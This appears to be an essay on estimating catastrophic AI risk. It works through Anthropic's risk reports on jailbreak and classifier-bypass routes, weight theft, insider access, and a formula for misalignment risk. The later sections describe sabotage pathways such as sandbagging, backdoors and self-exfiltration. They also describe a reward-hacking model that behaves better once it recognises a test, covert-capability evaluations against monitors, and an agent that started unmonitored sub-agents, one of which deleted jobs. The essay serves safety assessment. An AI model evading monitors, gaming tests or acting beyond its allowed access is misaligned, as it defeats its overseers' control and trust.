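| 3. Bought jailbreak | A seller who keeps it from Anthropic, and a purchase that escapes detection | All of these events would have to coincide |
| 4. Trusted customer | Approval for an exemption from the classifiers, or a stolen key belonging to a customer who has one | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys |
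| 5. Theft | The attacker steals the weights | Most attackers would find it very hard |
| 6. Someone else's theft | A thief makes an unprotected copy widely available | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would have to miss the release or fail to shut it down |
| 7. Redacted | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8. Harmless-looking questions | Innocent answers that together amount to significant help | The classifiers are designed to limit this tactic |

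Anthropic considers the public jailbreak the most likely variant and has the most evidence about it. It had earlier predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of none in at least the six months before the report, but acknowledged that it might not have had access to the private forums where people trade them. However, Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that outside testers and bounty hunters reported.

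The evidence for the other variants is weaker. Anthropic calls the abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", but it expected to grant more exemptions over time, which would make that branch more probable even if the vetting stayed as good. Because one variant is redacted, outsiders can argue that the total risk is at least as high as that of the riskiest route they can see, but they can't work out an upper limit.

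Anthropic's August report considers another route, in which an AI agent exempt from the classifiers might read a web page containing hidden instructions (a prompt injection) that make it work for an attacker. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, highlights an economic argument that this is extremely unlikely to help a weapon maker. If people could reliably hijack such agents, they would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, which is easier and pays better. Nobody seems to have managed it, which is good evidence against a dependable hijacking method but weaker evidence against a single patient attacker who needs only a few dozen answers and isn't seeking profit.

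Distillation lets an attacker skip obtaining the weights, a step that both theft variants treat as required. The attacker instead collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. The result is a private model with some of the original's abilities and none of its safeguards. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves noticeably at high-risk tasks. When Anthropic tested its defenses by training models on real transcripts, the defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The classifiers ought to keep the most dangerous biology out of the transcripts, so a distilled copy would probably be less useful to a weapon maker than the stolen original.

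These routes also affect one another. As rud.is notes, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes the other ways of getting unprotected answers. An assessor who lowers the estimate for distillation after a new defense may therefore need to raise the estimate for theft.

### The route through the contractors

None of the published variants covers Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran without the blocking classifiers for eleven months. The roughly 50,000 contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, and most of the contractors could ask whatever they liked. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging, so reviewers received no record of exchanges the classifiers would have flagged.

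The February report addressed a similar possibility in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that if its classifiers ever went down and the models answered harmful requests, it would treat the episode as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, though it expected such events to be rare. It also described regularly sending identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three blocked the same content. But the setting applied only to certain traffic, so a test prompt sent without it would presumably have been blocked as usual.

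The trusted-customer variant is closest to what happened, but Anthropic's reasons for thinking it unlikely didn't apply to the contractors. Anthropic vets customers before exempting them and monitors how they use the exemption. The vendors did their own vetting, and according to Anthropic's account in The Next Web, many of them couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

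A differently drawn tree might have caught this. Anyone who gets forbidden help from a model gets it either where the classifiers are running or where they aren't, so a tree split that way can't leave out any route. The jailbreaks and the harmless-looking questions belong on the first side. The exemptions and thefts belong on the second, along with a branch for any other traffic on Anthropic's own systems that the classifiers don't cover. An assessor might still have put too low a figure on that last branch, but would have had to ask somebody what was in it. thezvi makes a related point about likelihoods. On hearing that someone had got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had literally gone around them.

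The gap led Anthropic to restate its February rating for known weapons as "low", but the company still thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. One reason is that the conversations were mostly short, while it expects an attacker to need help over weeks. Another is that it found no clear misuse when it went back through the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the people had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

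This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon. It is weakest for anyone who had joined as a red-teamer, a job Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read about 8 percent. The argument from short conversations also assumes that a single exchange is unlikely to be enough, which thezvi disputes.

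Anthropic can believe, without contradiction, that nothing happened and that the February rating was too low, because the rating was about what could happen. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

### When the precondition already gives the harm

The best reason to discount a scenario is that its precondition already gives the attacker everything the scenario would. Raymond Chen, a Microsoft programmer, has been collecting security reports with this flaw since 2006 on his blog, *The Old New Thing*, under the title "It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway", a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A typical report describes how someone with full administrator rights can tamper with a system file to run any program, but an administrator can already run any program. Chen counts a bug as a security hole only if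 it lets people do something they otherwise couldn't.

The same reasoning rules out many AI scenarios. A jailbreak that works only for someone who has the model's weights adds no risk, because that person can retrain the model to stop refusing. The assessor can drop the jailbreak scenario without estimating how likely theft of the weights is. Theft and the harm that follows from it stay in the assessment as a separate branch.

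The hatchway argument is harder to apply when the precondition gives the attacker only part of what they need. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when making known weapons, because these groups could already make them. thezvi replies that making the job much easier still matters, and that the conclusion partly follows from the definition of "well-resourced". To use the argument here, Anthropic would have to show that such groups would be about as likely to try, and to succeed, without the model.

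The same mistake can occur in security scoring. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, gives a flaw a lower score if an attacker must already have some access to exploit it. Its version 3.1 user guide covers chaining, where an attacker uses several flaws in one attack. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker with no prior access run code with limited effects if a user can be tricked into helping. A second flaw can do severe damage, but exploiting it requires an ordinary account on the machine. Under the CVSS formula, the two flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 separately. Together they score 8.8 because the first provides the access that the second requires.

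Chen's argument and the CVSS advice are compatible. The second flaw lets someone with an ordinary account do severe damage, so it passes Chen's test. But needing an account isn't strong protection when another flaw on the same machine provides one.

A second incident on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows how this works with AI models. Contractor accounts were supposed to allow only assigned work, but a flaw in a data-collection platform let a few contractors get an API key (a code that gives software access to a model) and use models outside their work. The flaw was useful only to someone who already had such an account. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking classifiers. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic closed the hole on the day it learned of it from an outside tip. An assessor who had dismissed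 the flaw because "you'd already have to be an insider" would have been wrong, because these insiders had very little access until they used it. "Insider" covers both a contractor who rates answers and an engineer who can copy the weights, but only the engineer is already past the security boundary.

### Counting the same route twice

Assessors can also make the opposite mistake and count one route as two. The two theft variants on Anthropic's list both start with someone stealing the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a theft is 0.05. Given a theft, the chance that the thief passes the model directly to a would-be weapon maker is 0.6, and the chance that a published copy reaches one is 0.7. The routes then have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.035. Adding them gives 0.065, which is higher than the 0.05 chance of the theft that both require.

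Drawing the theft once, with an OR gate for what happens afterward, fixes this. If the two outcomes are independent once the theft has happened, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.88, and the probability of the whole branch is 0.05 × 0.88, or 0.044. Fault-tree analysts do this systematically by reducing a tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the harm. They drop any combination that contains a smaller sufficient one, and they count a shared event only once when they combine the rest.

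Overlap is easiest to miss when the routes have different names. The contractors' stolen key could fall under insiders, stolen credentials or unprotected platforms, and an assessor who gave each heading its own probability might count the same event three times.

Double counting routes is usually less dangerous than leaving one out, which can understate the probability by any factor. The true probability is at least that of the most likely route, so adding up eight routes can overstate it by a factor of eight at most, and only if all eight are really the same route.

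## Estimating weight theft and insider access

Two of the eight routes on Anthropic's list start with someone stealing the weights, and the route through the contractors started with people who already had legitimate access. To multiply by either precondition, an assessor needs its probability over a stated period. Anthropic instead describes theft as "very challenging for the majority of attackers". That may well be true, but the weights are still stolen if 99 attackers out of 100 fail and one succeeds.

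The probability depends on how many people might try in a year, how capable they are, and how often such people succeed against defenses like the developer's. Nobody knows any of this precisely, so the estimate should be a range.

### Attackers and security levels

The usual vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept both scales for a follow-up about protecting AI know-how:

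| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
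| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system that meets a security level can still be breached. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop criminal groups, so they still have some chance of success, and state hackers have a better chance. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. A first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

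RAND's experts also scored 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible each is for each class of attacker. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the scores can't be read as probabilities of theft. Better defenses and further steps make theft less likely than a score suggests, while repeated attempts make it more likely. For example, if each operation has a 2 percent chance of success and 20 independent ones take place in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

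The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about the strongest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An estimate for state attackers should therefore have a much wider range than one for criminals. RAND also gives reasons to expect such estimates to be too low. Most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

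The classes are also going out of date. AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several models, including Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without safeguards. One agent tried to hide malicious code in a public software project and used a second account to fake approval for the change, according to rud.is. RAND's list includes attacks through a target's software suppliers, and an assessor using RAND's 2024 judgments should now assume that more groups can carry out such attacks.

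### How hard theft is

Anthropic's protections for its stronger models are meant to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. For outsiders, this level of protection is close to RAND's SL3. In February, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". By August, rud.is reports, it had added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

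Other developers' positions are harder to establish. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gives a personal estimate of where the companies stand because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart also says some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops, though this is becoming less common.

There is a good case that weight theft is hard for the attackers Anthropic covers. Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes, and it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two days, and at 1 megabyte a second more than three weeks, with monitoring running throughout. Employees who want access to the weights need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and their permission expires. Staff computers run only approved software. Nobody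 can carry out sensitive operations from an unapproved network, even with valid credentials.

A thief therefore has to get in, gain the right permissions, deceive or recruit a second person, and move a very large file unnoticed. If these measures cut a criminal group's chance of success from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, they make every scenario that depends on such a theft ten times less likely, and an assessor should count that reduction.

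But the evidence for these measures is incomplete. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's limits on outgoing data as preliminary. Anthropic expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only once they became stricter. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. In August 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. An attacker also needs only one overlooked route. For example, stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from a less secure machine would bypass most of the protection around the main copy.

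### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard since May 14, 2025, eight days before it first released a model under the stronger protections. It defines sophistication by access, not by skill. Sophisticated insiders have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time, while basic insiders can't get access at all. By contrast, RAND's SL3 should also stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team.

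Anthropic described the amendment as minor. An outside AI safety researcher disputed this, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and it might be a large share of the technical staff. The researcher also noted that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that isn't secure against an employee may therefore not be secure against criminals using that employee's access, even though Anthropic's standard still covers criminals. Two-party approval partly addresses this, since one hijacked account shouldn't be enough. The timing also made the researcher suspect that Anthropic hadn't met the old standard, but there were innocent explanations, and outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

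Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk from amateur weapon makers, and that the risk from automating entry-level research doesn't depend on theft. The critic replied that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Both replies seem right, but they matter more for research than for weapons, because a long series of events has to follow a theft before it leads to a weapon.

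A later dispute concerned the staff of cloud companies. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its standard covers corporate espionage teams. Another critic argued that a cloud company's espionage team, with its executives' support, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights. A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the company's protections applied in every environment where it deployed models, and later that the May amendment had addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee thought "insider" naturally included people at partner companies with authorized access to the weights. The standard still covered people who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights, and this employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against them. Anthropic also requires partners to have equivalent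 controls, including protection against their own insiders.

The critic estimated that the broad reading of "sophisticated insider" covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100. An assessor can't give a useful figure for insider theft without knowing roughly how many people have access. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of success. The chance of a theft that year is about 0.25 percent with 100 such people and about 6 percent with 2,500.

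The critic also put the chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 percent. One reply was that the chance was close to zero, because getting caught would cost a cloud company far more than the weights were worth and could send executives to prison. The critic's figure covers only the decision to try, so the assessor would still have to multiply it by the chance of success to get the chance of theft.

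### What past incidents tell an assessor

By 2024, RAND had counted one clear case of a leading model leaking irretrievably and a second, more debatable one. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted it online. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately, so the cases are better evidence about the risk of leaks by partners than about the risk of theft by hackers.

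Prosecutions show that some employees are willing to steal. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding spent about a year copying confidential documents describing Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account, but didn't take model weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but didn't reach the systems that held its models.

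Know-how is easier to steal than weights, because a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible for attackers of every class. Trade-secret cases therefore help an assessor estimate how often insiders try to steal, but they are a poor guide to how often insiders would succeed in stealing several terabytes of weights.

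In the April 2026 case, contractors used Mythos Preview outside their work. Nobody took the weights, so the case is evidence about how insiders get unauthorized access to a model, not about weight theft. They had access for two weeks, which is long enough to matter to a weapon maker who needs sustained help. Rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a quick response doesn't prevent harm done before anyone notices.

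Access of this kind is probably much more common than weight theft, and many more people could obtain it. If each of the roughly 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms had a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously intending to build a weapon, the chance that at least one did would be about 39 percent. The 1 in 100,000 rate is invented and may be far too high, since very few people want to cause mass casualties. Still, even if a precaution makes each person unlikely to misuse the access, there can be a substantial chance that someone in a large group will.

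Suppose an assessor follows six leading developers for four years and finds no confirmed theft of weights from their own systems. If the yearly chance of a theft at each developer is p, and the years are independent, the chance of 24 developer-years without a theft is (1 − p)²⁴. This is 79 percent if p is 1 percent, 29 percent if p is 5 percent, and about 5 percent if p is 12 percent. The record is therefore evidence against rates above 12 percent, but it is compatible with both 1 percent and 5 percent. If only half of all thefts become known, the record is equally strong evidence only against rates above about 23 percent.

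### Building the range

History leaves a wide range, so the assessor also needs an estimate built up from the attackers. These figures are invented for a developer whose security is near SL3:

| Attacker | Attempts in a year | Chance each succeeds | Chance of theft | In Anthropic's scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs and opportunists | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Criminal groups and corporate spies | 5 | 1 in 500 | 1% | Yes |
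| Insiders with access to weight systems | 400 people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying | 1 in 4 | 1% | No |
| A state's targeted but standard operation | 1 in 2 chance of one | 1 in 10 | 5% | No |
| A state's top-priority operation | 1 in 20 chance of one | 1 in 2 | 2.5% | No |

If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.4 percent. Counting only the attackers in scope gives 1.2 percent, about an eighth as much. An assessor who uses 1.2 percent as the chance of theft is assigning the last three rows a probability of zero, even if unintentionally.

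The rows also show where further work would help most. Doubling the chance of success for every attacker in scope raises the total only from 9.4 to about 10.5 percent. If the chance of theft through a standard state operation could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the total ranges from about 6 to 24 percent. A developer could spend months refining its estimates for criminals and hardly change the overall figure. (A model that copies its own weights would need another row, whose probability depends on whether the model is misaligned.)

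Anthropic left state attackers out under its 2025 standard because it expected tests to confirm that the models wouldn't meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. But that reason concerns what happens after a theft, so the assessor should apply it to the later steps and keep the theft in the calculation. It also doesn't cover insiders, who may have few resources and could gain a great deal from a stolen model.

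Suppose a copy stolen by criminals or insiders has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching a would-be weapon maker, and a copy stolen by a state has a 1 in 100 chance, because states guard what they steal. The attackers in scope then add about 0.12 percentage points to the chance that a weapon maker obtains the model. The excluded attackers account for more than half of this risk, with insiders adding 0.1 points and states about 0.07. If the scenario is instead a state using the stolen model to speed up its own AI research, nearly all the risk comes from the excluded attackers. A developer could reasonably use the same security standard in both assessments, but each needs its own theft probability.

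### Longer periods and stronger motives

A small yearly probability of theft adds up over time. If the chance is a constant 3 percent a year, it is about 0.8 percent over three months, 14 percent over five years (1 − 0.97⁵), and 26 percent over ten years. A developer that reports every three to six months could therefore truthfully call theft very unlikely in each reporting period and still face a considerable risk over the life of its program. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy, so a theft in one period remains a problem in later ones.

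This calculation treats 3 percent as a stable rate. An assessor might instead mean that there is a 1 in 10 chance the defenses have a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk is 30 percent if they do and zero if they don't. The chance of theft in the first year is still 3 percent, but over five years it is only about 8 percent, because in most cases the flaw doesn't exist. The assessor therefore has to explain what the yearly figure represents before anyone extends it to a longer period.

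The yearly chance of theft is also unlikely to stay constant. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, and the incentive to steal it grows as Anthropic closes the other routes to unprotected answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic also expects to use more data centers with uneven security, and expects AI capabilities to improve faster than defenses. If the yearly chance rises by one percentage point a year, from 3 to 7 percent, the five-year total is about 23 percent, compared with 14 percent if it stays at 3. Better security could reverse the trend, but the developer would have to show that its defenses are improving faster than attackers' motivation and skills are growing.

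### When open-weight models catch up

Theft matters less once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no one needs to steal them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

The gap may have narrowed since then. In August 2026, a security blogger at rud.is judged that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 were already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. That is one person's impression rather than a measurement, so an assessor shouldn't conclude from it that the gap has closed.

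A company can also imitate a model by using its answers, without stealing its weights. In September 2026, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese companies it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A company that can build a good enough imitation this way has less reason to risk breaking in.

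If open-weight models match a new model after six months, a thief has only that long to gain a capability that isn't freely available. If the chance of theft is 3 percent a year, it is about 1.5 percent over those six months, and under 0.8 percent if the lag is three months. The assessor should use this shorter period to estimate the risk that theft adds at one level of capability. The full yearly figure still applies to the risk that someone steals whatever model is best at the time, because each new model has capabilities that open-weight models don't yet match.

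A published lag may also understate that lead if it compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, because a thief inside the company could take unreleased ones. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until it had stronger safeguards ready, and the weights were worth stealing throughout that time. General benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the skill a particular attacker needs. An assessor who relies on substitution should find an open-weight model that, with its safeguards removed, performs as well as the stolen model would on the dangerous task itself.

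Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, the marginal risk from stealing the closed one falls sharply, but the absolute risk can rise because getting the capability no longer requires a theft. In the invented example, a weapon maker had about a 0.3 percent chance of obtaining the stolen model in a year. With the open-weight model available, the chance of obtaining the same capability is close to 100 percent for anyone with suitable hardware. An assessor estimating absolute risk should then stop discounting for theft and assume unprotected access.

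## Estimating the chance of a misaligned model

Assessors can estimate the chance of theft by counting the groups that might try it and checking how often such groups have succeeded elsewhere, but they have no similar count for misalignment. Their evidence comes from training a model, testing it and watching it work, and a model that hid its misalignment well could distort all of it. Anthropic has published the fullest attempt at an estimate, in a series of reports that began with a trial run in October 2025.

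Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot, which dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later face under its own policy. Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic didn't consider these two points sufficient, so it also examined the most obvious pathways to sabotage one by one.

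In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 extended this argument, and the first full Risk Report made much the same one. Dangerous goals seemed unlikely from the start because of experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. Anthropic's tests then found none. The model also seemed unable to undermine those tests, because it was unreliable on complex tasks and had little ability to reason without leaving a visible trace.

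The April update for Claude Mythos Preview kept the conclusion about coherent goals, but added that Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also covered up what they did. Anthropic called this behavior undesirable but didn't think it significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

### Eight ways to cause a catastrophe

Since February, Anthropic has organized its risk reports around the same eight pathways:

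1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general (diffuse sandbagging).
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the training data of later models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and runs on its own.
6. It keeps an unauthorized copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
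8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Most of these pathways end before the catastrophe itself. In February, Anthropic prioritized sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 4 percent to 6 percent. It considered such sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything, but "highly plausible" if models worked with as little supervision as senior engineers. Between these two cases, the likelihood depends on whether the models have dangerous goals and how closely people monitor them.

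The February report also has a table that relates how often a model would have to act, and how complex its actions would have to be, to the factors that reduce the risk. The reasoning is that frequent sabotage and complex sabotage fail for different reasons. A model that holds back effort throughout safety research has to do so thousands of times, and testers and colleagues could notice any of them, although each instance may look like ordinary mediocre work. A model that copies its weights out may have to succeed only once, but it has to get past several security controls in the right order, and Opus 4.6 was too unreliable for that.

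A rare and simple action is harder to rule out. For example, planting a single flaw in important code takes little skill, and tests may never trigger the behavior. The risk is limited mainly because one flaw seldom causes a catastrophe unless something later exploits it, and a model that acts in separate sessions has trouble carrying a long plan from one session to the next.

### The August formula

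The August report covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release Model 2. The more capable model would therefore have no public track record.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. It first sets aside harm outside the eight pathways, along with misalignment that a person or another AI engineers on purpose. It then divides what is left into three types:

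- **Known misalignment** is misalignment of a form and size that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would affect a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

The two unknown types count only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the pathways. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

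risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The sum of the three products is the risk from the eight pathways. Anthropic describes the factors in words. In the table below, the words are Anthropic's and the figures are invented, with "harm" standing for the chance of a catastrophe during the period if nothing stopped it:

| Type | Exists | Harm if it exists | Left unmitigated | Product |
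| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 1 (already observed) | 0.002 (low, Claim 2) | 0.2 (low, Claim 5) | 0.0004 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 (very low, Claim 3) | 0.2 (no separate claim) | 0.4 (somewhat low, Claim 6) | 0.0008 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 (Claim 4) | 0.02 (low, Claim 4) | 0.2 (low, Claim 5) | 0.0004 |

The total is 0.0016, or 1 in 625, which is "very low" on the scale used earlier. thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it helps, since nobody knows how to measure the factors. An assessor who uses it must at least state which factor is supposed to be small. When misalignment is known, the first factor can't be small, so the case depends entirely on limited harm and working safeguards.

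The two remaining claims deal with what Anthropic set aside. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough, which thezvi disputes. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, because it would be hard to plant a capable backdoor unnoticed and few people would want to use one to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could plant a flaw for a modest purpose and do much more damage than they intended.

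### Why pervasive misalignment seems unlikely

Claim 3 is the most important in the table, because a pervasively misaligned model would be very dangerous and Anthropic is only mildly confident of stopping it. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments. It has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behavior was easy to spot. It thinks the training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment without any sign along the way. Its alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations before and during internal use, found no such misalignment.

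The fourth argument depends on how a misaligned model would behave under testing. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 5 percent, and a harmless model passes the assessment 95 percent of the time. A pass lowers the probability of dangerous misalignment to about 1.1 percent if a dangerous model would pass 20 percent of the time, but only to about 4.2 percent if it would pass 80 percent of the time because it can tell when it is being tested.

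Anthropic argues that a model's awareness that it is being tested only partly undermines its assessment. thezvi thinks this awareness would undermine the assessment much more in the cases that matter, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to behave well in a test. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment, and Claude raised the related worry that the models may have learned in training to do well on the assessment itself.

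An experiment in the August report shows how this might happen. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, which is called reward hacking. The resulting model cheated more often when a task seemed to have a grader, and looked fairly well aligned in settings without one. But when researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for reward hacking, the model cheated much less, and often reasoned that the test rewarded holding back. A developer that tested the model only in settings without a grader, or told it what the test was for, would have underestimated its misalignment.

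Claim 4 is about context-dependent misalignment, which might appear when a model thinks nobody is testing it or when it has a lot to gain. The claim is weaker than Claim 3 because its support is similar but each piece of evidence covers less. Anthropic therefore also relies on the number of things a current model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. thezvi finds the arguments thin and doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind.

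### Claims that fail together

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without a visible trace, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at limiting misbehavior to well-chosen moments. Claim 1 isn't a factor in the formula.

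Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for something and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the models can't hide it. If Claim 1 is false, earlier models may have been misaligned without anyone noticing, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence, known misalignment may be worse than it appears, and monitoring catches less. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would also fail.

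With the invented figures, raising only the chance of pervasive misalignment from 0.01 to 0.05 brings the total to about 1 in 210. But if Claim 1 is false, the other entries should change too. Suppose the chance of context-dependent misalignment doubles to 0.2, and the fractions left unmitigated rise to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 from top to bottom. The total would then be 0.0124, or about 1 in 80, nearly eight times the original figure. An assessor who tested the claims one at a time would miss this increase.

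Claim 1 must also be retested for each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes that model as the first to do better than Mythos Preview on these tests. On LinuxArena, one of the tests of covert behavior, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Mythos Preview scored 15 percent in both settings, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time.

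Anthropic concluded that Claim 1 was about as strong as before, because the monitor had improved along with the model. That comparison is fair for Anthropic's own systems. The claim is therefore about the gap between a model and its monitor, so a rating that relies on the claim can become outdated whenever either changes.

### Catching the model in time

Claim 5 covers what happens after a model starts to misbehave, and its main argument is itself a chain. For reversible harms other than diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where Anthropic monitors, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem.

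If each of these steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding given the ones before, the whole sequence succeeds about 66 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, that falls to about 41 percent. Adding steps to a chain usually makes a harm look less likely, but here every step must succeed for the safeguards to work, so each extra step makes them look weaker.

Repeated attempts make the argument persuasive. If monitoring has a 5 percent chance of catching any one attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. A model that has learned where it isn't monitored could make all 50 attempts there without being caught.

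An accident described in the August report illustrates such a gap. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, but they might not notice a small change to a safety experiment. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the accident.

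The last step, fixing the problem, is also uncertain. thezvi points out that staff already detect and tolerate some misbehavior, so a more dangerous kind would have to look different to prompt a stronger response.

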